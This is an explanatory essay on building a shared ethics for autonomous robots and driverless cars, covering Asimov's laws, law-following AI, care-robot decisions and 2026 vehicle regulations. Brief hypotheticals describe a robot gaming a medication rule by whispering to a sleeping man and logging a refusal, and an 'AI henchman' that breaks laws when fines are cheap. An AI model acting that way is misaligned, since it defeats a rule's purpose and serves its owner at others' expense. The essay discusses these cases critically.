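# A shared ethics for autonomous robots and vehicles: agreeing on it, fitting it to law and custom, and making machines follow it

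## The machines in question and what a shared ethics would mean

A shared ethical framework for autonomous machines is a set of principles and rules that the people affected accept and that applies to many machines from different makers. It is part of robot ethics, or machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave when they act without step-by-step human control. For decades, many of the field's examples came from fiction. Now driverless cars carry paying passengers in American cities, and robots move goods, clean floors and guide visitors, so somebody has to decide what standards these machines follow.

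### Which machines

An autonomous embodied system is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. The term covers driverless cars, delivery robots, care robots, humanoids, drones and armed systems. It excludes chatbots because they have no body. It also excludes many of the 5 million industrial robots working in factories in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026), because a machine such as a welding arm that repeats a programmed movement does not choose its actions.

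The most advanced of these machines choose actions differently from older robots. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language-action models, which control a robot much as a chatbot writes a sentence. The model receives camera images and an instruction in words, both cut into small units called tokens. It then predicts the next tokens, and the robot's software turns these into movement. Engineers don't have to list the possible actions beforehand. Someone can tell such a robot to tidy the kitchen, and it must work out that the pill box beside the sink is not rubbish. Perlo and colleagues report that robots have already unpacked groceries with little prior context, but warn that a humanoid might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to foresee the fall. They concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for the latest stage of ordinary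 robotics. A driverless car has a narrower job, since its passenger gives it only a destination, but it too must interpret scenes that its engineers never saw.

Cars are the furthest along. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state regulators' data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reported just over 14 million trips across all its cities so far that year. Waymo's remote staff still helped a stopped car about 4 times for every 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026.

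Robots that work among people sell in large numbers, but few of them are humanoids. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Most current humanoid applications are specialized, and many need a remote human operator. According to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), most of the 7,000 went to institutions and companies developing AI models, which leaves few for private homes. Perlo and colleagues note that armed forces already use AI-controlled drones to kill, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat in 2025.

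Scale changes the ethical problem even where each choice looks minor. Suppose one ride in 10,000 brings an awkward choice, such as whether to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. A person who makes two trips a day would face it about once in fourteen years and would improvise. Waymo's California cars would have faced it about 150 times in September 2026, and those running the same software would tend to make the same choice. The choice is then a company's policy rather than a driver's split-second judgement, so other people can reasonably ask to see it and dispute it.

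### Law, custom and principle

A norm is any standard of conduct. Norms for machines come from law, custom and ethics, and an example shows how these differ. A care robot enters a bathroom at night and finds its user, an 84-year-old woman, awake on the floor. She tells the robot to go away and not to call anyone.

Law consists of rules that a state, or a body it empowers, makes and enforces. Depending on the country, the law may give a mentally capable adult the right to refuse treatment, require the company caring for the woman to call for help in an emergency, and restrict who may see pictures from the robot's camera. None of these rules settles what the robot should do. For example, the woman's right to refuse depends on her being mentally capable, and she may not be after hitting her head.

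A custom is an unwritten rule that people in a place follow and expect others to follow. Where she lives, neighbours might ring a daughter before ringing an ambulance, and anyone who found her undressed would look away and fetch a towel. No court would punish a visitor who did otherwise, but the woman would still feel insulted, and if the robot did so, she might switch it off the next day.

An ethical principle is a general standard that does not determine what to do in a given case. When a person may need help, respect for her choices favours leaving her alone, while preventing harm favours calling for help. Almost everyone accepts both principles, but they do not settle how many minutes a robot should wait or how it should interpret slurred speech. The robot also needs a rule that specifies which signs to check and how to respond.

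The three kinds of norm can conflict in a single act. If the robot sends live video to an emergency line, it may comply with the law but break local custom and override the woman's choice. If it withdraws, it honours her choice and perhaps the law, but she may lie there with a broken hip until morning. An engineer who checks the design only against the law would miss much of what the woman and her family care about.

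### What "shared" can mean

People who call for a shared ethics for machines may want the same rules in every machine, rules that the people affected accept, or rules common to many countries. A framework can meet any one of these aims without meeting the others.

A pedestrian at a crossing cannot tell which company wrote the software in an approaching car, so uniform rules for yielding would help her predict what it will do. But five manufacturers could agree on uniform rules in a closed meeting, without anyone else's consent. Also, if every care robot follows the same badly written rule about falls, the rule fails in every home, whereas competing rules would at least let regulators compare results.

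Acceptance is harder to get, partly because the machines also affect people who aren't customers. A robotaxi's passenger has agreed to terms of service, but the cyclist beside the car hasn't. Acceptance can also stay local. One town might welcome a rule that keeps delivery robots off the pavement near a school at closing time, and the next town might find it absurd. A majority can also accept a rule that a minority finds intolerable, and the woman on the bathroom floor may be in that minority.

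Agreement between countries is a further kind, because governments can sign a common text without asking their residents. Countries can also share a principle while having different rules. Cars keep left in Britain and right in France, but both rules rest on the principle that drivers should keep to the side where others expect them. The objection that ethics varies too much between cultures for machines to share it may therefore apply to rules but not to principles.

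The definition of a shared ethical framework given at the start includes both acceptance and a good deal of uniformity, but does not specify how many countries the framework should cover. It refers to many machines rather than all, because a nursing robot and an armed drone may have too little in common for one set of rules.

### How much ethics a machine needs

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how deeply ethics is built into them. The weakest class, ethical impact agents, includes anything whose actions do good or harm, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns a pilot of nearby ground and the cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information, decide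 what to do in a range of situations and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

In the bathroom scene, a fall detector that rings an emergency line whenever its sensor trips would be an implicit agent. Its designer has done all the ethical thinking, and the device has no way to take the woman's refusal into account. An explicit agent would weigh her refusal against the signs of injury, and a full agent would also be conscious of doing so.

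Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that one machine can belong to several classes and that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. For example, a car can have both an emergency brake that works by reflex and software that plans its route through a crowd. Some researchers give the AI model that directs a robot a list of rules in ordinary language, called a robot constitution. It is debatable whether the model reasons from those rules or imitates text in which people do. Moor's wording does not require an answer, since an explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles.

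Moor recommended explicit agents as the goal. He thought full agents were too ambitious for the time being, and that stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". To the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics, he replied that a computer plays chess well without any awareness of the game, provided that it gets the right information and processes it properly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people disagree about what counts as a good act, whereas they agree that a good chess move is one that helps to win. Moor saw this difficulty and proposed judging robots mainly by the reasons they give, as people often judge one another. That test was more demanding in 2009 than it is today, because a language model can now write a persuasive defence of almost any action.

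The objection Moor thought most serious was that computers lack common sense. Models trained on huge amounts of text and images have since weakened it considerably, though the glass of milk on the tilted table suggests that it still has some force. Another of his points has held up better. Even if a robot is competent to decide what someone should eat for dinner, that person may have good reason to want to decide for herself. Likewise, judging the injuries of the woman on the bathroom floor better than she could would not give a robot the right to overrule her.

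Other writers dispute the classification itself. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four levels still have regulatory value now that the European Union has its AI Act. If Wandmacher is right, saying that a robot "decided" to call an ambulance is shorthand for saying that a system people built and set running called one. That would matter a great deal for blame but much less for the content of the rules, because the woman needs the right response whether or not the robot counts as an agent.

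### Asimov's laws and how they fail

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, who first stated them in full in his story "Runaround", published in March 1942. Put briefly, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
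3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics have the features people tend to want from a shared ethics for machines: they are short and general, apply to every robot, and come in order of priority. Asimov used them in his stories mostly to show how such rules go wrong.

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, have a life-support system that will soon fail for lack of selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, but Speedy does not come back. The men find him running in a huge circle around the pool and talking nonsense. The area near the selenium is dangerous to robots, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law in him because he was expensive. Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law acted on Speedy only weakly. At the distance where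 the two laws balanced, Speedy could neither advance nor retreat.

Asimov gives no numbers, but invented ones make the mechanism clear. If the casual order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 200 divided by his distance in metres, the two balance at 100 metres, so he circles there. An urgent order with a strength of 20 would have brought him to within 10 metres. When the men put a chemical in his path that could destroy him, they only strengthen the push. If it doubles, he circles at 200 metres instead. Roughly the same thing happens in the story, where he changes his route and settles into a new balance. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law, which is stronger than the other two, makes Speedy break off and rescue him.

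As written, the laws rank obedience above self-preservation without exception. Speedy's brain treats them as forces of varying strength, so a cautious factory setting and an order given offhandedly are enough to cancel the ranking. A strict ranking would have stopped the circling, but it would also have sent the robot straight into danger on a careless request. The robot might then have been lost, along with the selenium that the men needed to survive. Neither version requires a robot to consider the purpose of an order.

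The laws' general wording also causes problems. Moor observed that the First Law, applied thoroughly, might oblige a robot to "roam the world" preventing harm, or to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. In the case of the woman on the bathroom floor, the laws require the robot to override her refusal whenever it foresees any harm, even a bruise, because her refusal is an order and the First Law outranks orders. Many people would think this wrong. Handling her against her will might also be a harm, but the law does not define the word. An armed robot could not do what its owners bought it for without breaking the First Law.

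Anyone who wants to improve on Asimov's laws must first find out whether existing law is enough and what else binds these machines. The next steps are to measure what people agree on and choose principles where they disagree. The remaining work is to write precise rules, decide how the machines should act when duties conflict, build and test the machines, and enforce the rules.

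## Deciding whether the law is enough

The simplest replacement for Asimov's laws is the law people already live under. On this view, a care robot needs no ethics of its own. Its makers should design it to obey the rules that would bind a human carer and leave everything else to its owner. Machine ethicists reply that robots also need ethical principles for the many situations the law doesn't cover. Their critics agree that the law is not enough, but want people rather than machines to make the moral decisions.

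### The case for relying on law

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the arguments for building law into AI systems, beginning with who writes the rules. At present, an AI company's staff usually write the document that sets out how a model should behave, with little public input. In a democracy, citizens can watch and influence the making of a statute, and can later reverse it. People who disagree about whether an act is right can often still agree on how to find out whether it is lawful.

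Law is also more detailed than a company's list of principles. Courts have applied words such as "reasonable" to disputes for centuries, and each ruling makes the next case a little easier to decide. A company that tells its robot to "be fair" has to work out for itself what that means in each situation. Law also sets different duties for different roles, and it can change without anyone reopening the whole debate. If a town lowers the speed limit outside a school, every car designed to obey the law should follow the new limit that day, if its maps are up to date.

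Much of *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) concerns the limits of punishment. The paper is about AI agents that work on computers, but its reasoning also applies to robots. A human employee may refuse to break the law for her boss because she fears prison or a lawsuit, and also because she respects the law for its own sake. A machine has neither motive unless someone builds it in. The paper calls a machine an "AI henchman" if it serves its owner loyally and weighs legal penalties like any other drawback.

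Suppose a delivery robot can save two dollars' worth of time by stopping on a wheelchair ramp. The fine is 60 dollars, and wardens catch one offence in 50, so the expected cost of each offence is 1.20 dollars. A robot that breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its owner would block the ramp every time. The city could raise the fine above 100 dollars, but it would have to repeat that calculation for every rule and every robot. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead require designers, at least where the stakes are high, to build machines that refuse illegal orders and otherwise stay loyal to the people they work for. Human agents already work on these terms, since an employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction.

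Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that have no legal personality.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the alternative to law is usually the values of whoever built the machine. In early 2024 Google's image generator, which the company had adjusted to produce more diverse pictures, drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. It also refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics on customers who had asked for nothing illegal. People fight over statutes and court rulings too, but they mostly agree on where to find them and which court has the last word, while no court has the last word on ethics.

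These are good reasons to make machines obey the law, but weaker reasons for a manufacturer to stop at legal compliance. Neither group of writers stops there. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as necessary but not sufficient. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that law should be the only constraint, and they leave room for machines to reason about morality as well.

### Bad laws, local laws and loopholes

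Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-designed machine must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. If machines chose which laws to follow, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone, and over time the rule of law might erode. One response they discuss is to require machines to respect human rights under international law where national law violates them. This would help in the worst cases, but somebody has to judge when a national law violates a human right. A robot that made this judgement would be doing the moral reasoning that a law-only design was supposed to avoid.

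O'Keefe and colleagues admit that law-following machines could become tools of repression in an autocracy. A household robot designed to follow the law would report a dissident guest if a statute required it. A human cleaner might choose not to, and such quiet disobedience has protected many people. The case for taking a machine's values from law depends on how the law was made, so it is much weaker in countries where citizens have no say.

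Law also differs from place to place. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for the law a system should follow, including the law where it operates, where its servers are and where the people it affects live. Having a body makes the choice easier, because a car at a crossing is in only one country and can look up the rules there. A care robot in Lyon that sends video to support staff in Manila is a harder case. Lawyers have long experience with conflicts between legal systems, so these differences are more a burden on manufacturers than a refutation of relying on law. They still matter for a shared ethics, because machines that relied on law alone would share a disposition to obey it but would change their conduct at every border.

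Lawmakers wrote existing law for people, and Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, counts this among the main obstacles to aligning very capable AI agents with the law. Many offences depend on what the offender intended, and it is unclear what a machine intends. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a practical solution, which is to judge the outward act. Under this approach, a sales robot complies with a ban on deceptive trading if it never makes a false statement to get someone's money, whatever happens inside it. Lawmakers also don't expect people to obey the law perfectly. A car that never broke a traffic rule might go against practices that the public and even legislators accept, such as speeding to hospital in an emergency.

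A machine can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a regulation requires a care robot to offer medicine at eight o'clock and record the answer. At eight, the robot whispers the offer to a sleeping man, hears no reply and records that he did not accept. It has complied, but the man has missed his medicine. Kolt and colleagues propose that machines learn the methods judges use, including reading a rule in the light of its purpose. This should prevent the robot's mistake, because the purpose of the regulation is obvious. In less obvious cases, the robot would have to work out which harms the rule was meant to prevent and how much they matter, which makes legal interpretation hard to separate from ethical judgement.

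O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a machine facing an unclear law might follow its best prediction of what a court would decide. They point out that some rules, such as those that bind a government's executive branch, never come before a court, so there is little to base a prediction on. The problem is probably worse in the home, because hardly anyone sues over things like being woken too early.

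### The case for ethical rules in the machine

*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, opens with two residents of an assisted-living facility quarrelling over a television remote. They want to watch different programmes, and the robot gives the remote to the one who missed her favourite show the day before. No statute covers this decision. If the robot treated every lawful choice as equally good, it could give the remote to the same resident every day, and the others would soon want the robot removed.

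The Andersons argue that engineers cannot foresee every such situation, and that forbidding a robot to do anything with an ethical side could needlessly keep it from tasks that would greatly improve people's lives. They would instead give the robot a principle it can apply to new cases. They tried this with a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot has duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, who is assumed to be a competent adult. Any of these duties can be outweighed by another.

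To find out when a robot should challenge a patient who refuses medication, the Andersons gave a machine-learning program cases in which people had already judged the right decision. The program derived a general principle that the robot should challenge the refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons then programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to follow this principle. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm takes to develop, with similar figures for the benefit of taking it. The robot recalculates as time passes. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes better than staying silent, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

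The demonstration had only a few possible actions, and much of the ethical judgment was in the numbers the doctor entered. But it showed that a robot can take account of a refusal without either giving in at once or ignoring it, which Asimov's First Law does not allow for.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, came to a similar view from military work. In a 2017 Robohub interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he defined an ethical robot as one that complies with people's ethical and social norms, which in some cases are set out in international, national or local law. His "ethical governor", a component at the end of a robot's control system, permits or blocks actions. The military version took its constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. For example, it would block a robot from firing on someone who had surrendered.

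Arkin's group later adapted the governor for people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that the carer no longer sees the usual signs of emotion and the relationship suffers. The robot was to step in when, for example, the two started yelling at each other or one began to leave the room. The group had no equivalent of the laws of war to work from, so it based the rules on guides for occupational therapists. This supports the machine ethicists' case rather well, because outside the battlefield the group had to rely on a profession's idea of good conduct instead of law. The project offers little evidence beyond that, because in early 2017 the group was still testing with people aged 50 or older who did not have Parkinson's. Arkin also insisted on narrow uses, since nobody could capture the whole of human morality or even all the laws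 of war.

One objection is that people disagree about ethics, so any principle built into a machine will reflect someone's particular views. The complaint about Google's image generator was the same. The Andersons reply that robots work in limited settings where most ethicists would agree on what is permissible, and that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree. But withholding autonomy only works if the robot has a safe default, such as contacting a person who can decide. In the case of the woman on the bathroom floor, the dispute is about whether to contact anyone, and if the robot does nothing, she stays there.

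### The case for leaving moral decisions to people

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think the whole project is a mistake. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can do good or harm, and its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, yet the operator still decides. If a machine might hurt someone, engineers can add a guard, as they do with lawnmowers, or keep it out of places where it is dangerous.

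Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that calling a robot moral misleads people, who may come to believe that it cares about them. In their view, ethics covers freedom, rights and competing ideas of a good life, so a machine that only avoids injuring people is safe rather than ethical. And if robots became better than people at moral reasoning, people who relied on them might lose the skill through lack of practice. They ask for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

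Joanna Bryson's objection is about what people would owe such machines. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that people choose, rather than discover, whether an AI system counts as a moral agent or as something that can be wronged, because they design both the machines and the ethical systems around them. She doubts that any coherent ethics would favour giving machines this status, and concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her earlier position as one in which robots serve people and owners answer for their robots.

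Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, found that robots described as ethical by their builders worked only in very constrained settings. She saw some value in continuing the research, but thought it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people involved. Language models have since widened what a robot can interpret, which weakens her point about constrained settings. Her worry about social understanding is harder to dismiss, because a robot that describes a family argument accurately may still misjudge what the family needs.

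Formosa and Ryan give the most thorough reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They accept that a toaster needs only to be safe, but say that safety is not enough to guide a robot when inaction would allow harm, when protecting one person endangers another, or when protecting someone means overriding their choice. In their example of the last case, a robot designed purely for safety would keep pressing a patient to take medicine he has refused. They argue that a machine may need to make moral judgements in cases like these if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

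That last condition is easy to meet in a car about to crash, where no human could answer in time, but much harder to meet in a care home, where a nurse is usually a minute away. Formosa and Ryan still think care robots should eventually make moral judgements, because these robots will have to weigh safety against other values in real time. Their condition supports this where a robot cannot reach anyone soon enough, as may happen at night in a private home, but much less where a nurse is on hand. They do want the choice made context by context, with particular caution where robots look after vulnerable people.

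Robbins has since proposed that engineers avoid the hard contexts by "enveloping" AI, much as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes in a box. For driverless cars, the box would be a set of special roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would still be exposed to human drivers, who may well be more dangerous, and that an animal or a broken-down car could still turn up inside the box. They answer the worry about obligations to robots by separating moral reasoning from consciousness, so that a car that weighs the safety of two pedestrians has no more claim to kindness than one that doesn't.

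Much of the disagreement is about when a moral decision should be made. Suppose a woman who has been drinking is fleeing a violent partner, and her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this case to show that it is often unclear what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a lock that cannot consider her situation is hardly an improvement. Both points are fair, but the lock's designer had already made a moral decision by ranking sobriety above escape, without thinking of someone in her position. An override that started the car and alerted the police might serve her better than either a plain lock or one that reasons.

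In the other example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it hard to say whether a good robot would fetch it. Formosa and Ryan think it usually should, because people don't normally force healthy choices on one another. A designer can make that the default, with an exception for someone who is already very drunk, so the robot doesn't need to reason about ethics.

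The disagreement is partly about words. In the machine ethicists' reply, Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) count machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes as one kind of artificial moral agent. Moor calls these implicit agents, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call them safe robots. The two sides still disagree about how much a machine should work out for itself, but they are closer than they sound on whether the law is enough. If designers must make the moral decisions, they need standards for making them, and the law supplies only some of those. The robot's rules therefore still involve ethics, even if the robot does no ethical reasoning itself.

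### Four decisions

Traffic law almost completely settles whether a driverless car should stop at a red light, so the car needs no theory of why it should. The law leaves more open at amber. In many countries a driver must stop at amber unless it is unsafe to do so, and engineers have to turn "unsafe" into a number. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and 30 metres from the line can stop by slowing at about 3.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. At 15 metres it would have to brake twice as hard, close to an emergency stop, and a van behind might hit it. Engineers must choose a threshold between the two, and their choice divides a small risk between the people in the van and the people at the crossing. They can make that choice months ahead and publish it, so the car itself doesn't need to do any moral reasoning.

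**Waking a sleeping user for medicine.** The law typically lets a competent adult refuse treatment and requires a care provider to take reasonable care. But a sleeping man has neither refused nor agreed, and there is probably no statute on how to weigh his sleep against a late dose. The Andersons' method at least makes that weighing explicit. Suppose a dose is due at 2 a.m., the man normally wakes at 7, and his doctor rates the harm of waking him as 1 unit. Missing a cholesterol tablet does at most 1 unit of harm, building up evenly over 24 hours, so by 7 the harm is only about 0.2 and the robot lets him sleep. Missing a drug that prevents seizures does up to 4 units over 8 hours, so the robot wakes him at 4 a.m., when the harm reaches 1.

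These invented figures also expose a flaw in a robot that compares only the present levels of harm and disturbance. A nurse would see at 2 a.m. that the man would not wake by himself in time, and would wake him at once, since waiting until 4 would interrupt his sleep just the same and add two hours of risk. The result also depends heavily on the value of sleep. If the doctor rates waking him at 3 instead of 1, the harm reaches only 2.5 by 7 and the robot never wakes him. The man should probably set that value himself, which he can do in the afternoon. His answer would satisfy van Wynsberghe and Robbins on most nights, because a person would have made the decision. The robot would need its own judgement only when something unexpected happened, for instance if he had gone to bed with a fever.

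**Telling relatives about a fall.** Suppose the woman from the bathroom slips again a week later, gets up unhurt and asks the robot not to tell her daughter. Privacy law in many countries would support her. It often makes exceptions for emergencies, but this isn't one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also warn that information leaked from a home robot can lead to blackmail, stalking or a refused mortgage. So far the law and her wishes agree, and the robot should keep quiet.

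Then the daughter rings and asks the robot whether her mother has fallen. If the robot refuses to answer, she will guess that her mother has. It could lie and say no, which is often legal within a family. The law may protect the information without settling how a robot should protect it. A third fall in a month would make the question harder, because the falls might be a sign of an illness that the mother would want treated. Families also differ in whether a daughter would expect to hear of every stumble or think it intrusive to ask. The mother can decide much of this when she sets up the robot. For example, she can have it reply "I don't discuss your mother's health without her permission" whether or not she has fallen. But she may change her mind, or her memory may fail, and the robot's designers have to decide whose instructions it should follow then.

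**Refusing a lawful but cruel order.** A teenager tells the family's robot to imitate his visiting cousin's stammer all afternoon. In most places this probably breaks no law, so a robot that obeys every lawful order from its user would do it. The Andersons take a similar case from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself and the Second Law requires him to obey.

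Refusing the fourth glass of wine would override a person's choice about her own life, which is a reason against refusing. Mocking the stammer is different because it harms someone else, who has not agreed to it. Refusing also barely restricts the teenager, who can still mock his cousin without the robot's help. If the robot lectured him, reported him to his parents or held him back, it would interfere with his freedom and would need a much better justification. A designer can therefore make a robot that readily refuses to take part in cruelty but intervenes against it only with strong justification.

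The question of whether the robot must recognise cruelty for itself is harder to avoid here than in the medicine case. No designer can list every way of humiliating a cousin, and a ban on imitating people would stop the robot from playing charades. The robot has to distinguish a joke the cousin shares from one at his expense, and the quickest way to find out may be to ask him.

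## Listing the laws, standards and codes that already apply

By December 2026, governments, standards bodies and research councils had written many documents about how robots and driverless cars should behave. Some cover questions that ordinary law leaves open, such as whether a robot may pass for a person or encourage its owner to depend on it. A company that overlooks these documents may break a rule without noticing, or spend months drafting one that already exists. Anyone writing ethical rules for a machine should first list the rules that already apply to it.

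### How to make the list

Sorting the documents by legal force shows engineers which ones they must follow. Binding law includes treaties that the country has joined, and a company that breaks it may face fines, lawsuits or a ban on sales. A mandatory standard is a technical document that manufacturers must meet by law, while a voluntary standard is one they can choose to use. A declaration sets out principles that states or organisations endorse without taking on a legal duty. Each entry should record who agreed to the document, how it requires the machine to behave, the consequences of a breach and when it takes effect.

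A voluntary standard can gain legal weight. Under EU product law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed by the European Commission, can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard must prove that its machine meets those requirements another way. A court may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Proposals have no legal force, but they belong on the list, marked as proposals, because a robot designed in 2026 may go on sale in 2028, when some of them may be in force.

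Most of these documents address manufacturers, and much of what they require is testing, record-keeping and reporting. The entry on how the machine itself should behave is often short.

### Driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules do not cover assisted driving, in which a person remains the driver.

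The forum adopted two texts with much the same content because the countries belong to different agreements. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds them, and a car approved in one can be sold in another. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and is the version for Canada, China and the United States, which never joined the 1958 agreement. Each of these governments decides whether to turn it into law.

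In early December 2026, neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation yet governed cars on the road. The 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation, so Regulation No. 185 could not take effect before late December. Even a government that agrees to it may choose not to apply it from the start (United Nations, 2026). Each country must make its own rules to put the global technical regulation into effect. Canada consulted the public on the draft in spring 2026, and the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sandhu and colleagues expected broader implementation in 2027.

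Under both texts, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, backed by evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. The car must avoid collisions, obey traffic law, carry out a safe fallback manoeuvre when it can't continue, and record what it does. The manufacturer must report serious events promptly, submit safety data every year and be able to shut the system down remotely. Only two of the seven groups of requirements that Sandhu and colleagues list are mainly about how the car drives.

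The rules also assume that a car does not change its driving by learning on the road. This keeps approval meaningful, because cars in traffic run the same software that the manufacturer tested. It also means that a car that handles an unusual crossing badly will keep doing so until the manufacturer sends an update.

The main test is whether the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose all the drivers in a city cause 4 injury crashes per million miles, but those who are sober, awake and off the phone cause only 2.5. A driverless fleet that causes 3 is safer than the average driver but fails the test, by 5 crashes over 10 million miles. The test does not settle who bears the remaining risk. A fleet could reach 2.5 by protecting its passengers very well while hitting more cyclists than a careful driver would,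 and a single figure for overall safety would not show this. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took up that sort of question in 2017.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same benchmark. The government must write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. That wording leaves some room for the occasional lapses that legislators tolerate in human drivers, but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable.

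Perlo and colleagues highlight two roles that the Act created: the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer, and the operator of a vehicle with no user in charge. These companies stand in for the driver while the car drives itself. If a car falls short, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. In 2025 the government planned to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The benchmark was already in statute in late 2026, but on that timetable the full approval system was still a year away.

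In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states regulate how they are driven. In California, a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to operate autonomous vehicles, and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Since July 2026, a 2024 statute, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed California police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule; before then, officers had no one to ticket if the car was empty. The statute also requires companies to direct their cars away from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.

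Arizona requires less than California. A company must certify in writing that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and it must give the police a plan for dealing with them. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires commercial driverless services to get state authorisation, which the state can suspend. California's two-minute rule stops applying when a car crosses into Arizona, but the car's owner would probably keep the rule switched on everywhere, because one version of the software is cheaper to maintain than two. A strict state can therefore set the practical standard for its neighbours without any agreement between them.

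Smaller machines do not fit well into any of these regimes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the global technical regulation as covering two categories of vehicle, broadly those that carry people and those that carry goods. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need their own category in future. A delivery robot on a pavement in late 2026 is therefore subject mostly to local rules and general product safety law.

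### Robots under European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, will be the main law for robots that work among people in Europe. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists this date alongside those of the other main instruments. Manufacturers may not sell a machine in the EU if it does not comply, and national authorities can order it off the market. An independent body must check compliance for some machines, including those whose safety functions depend on machine learning.

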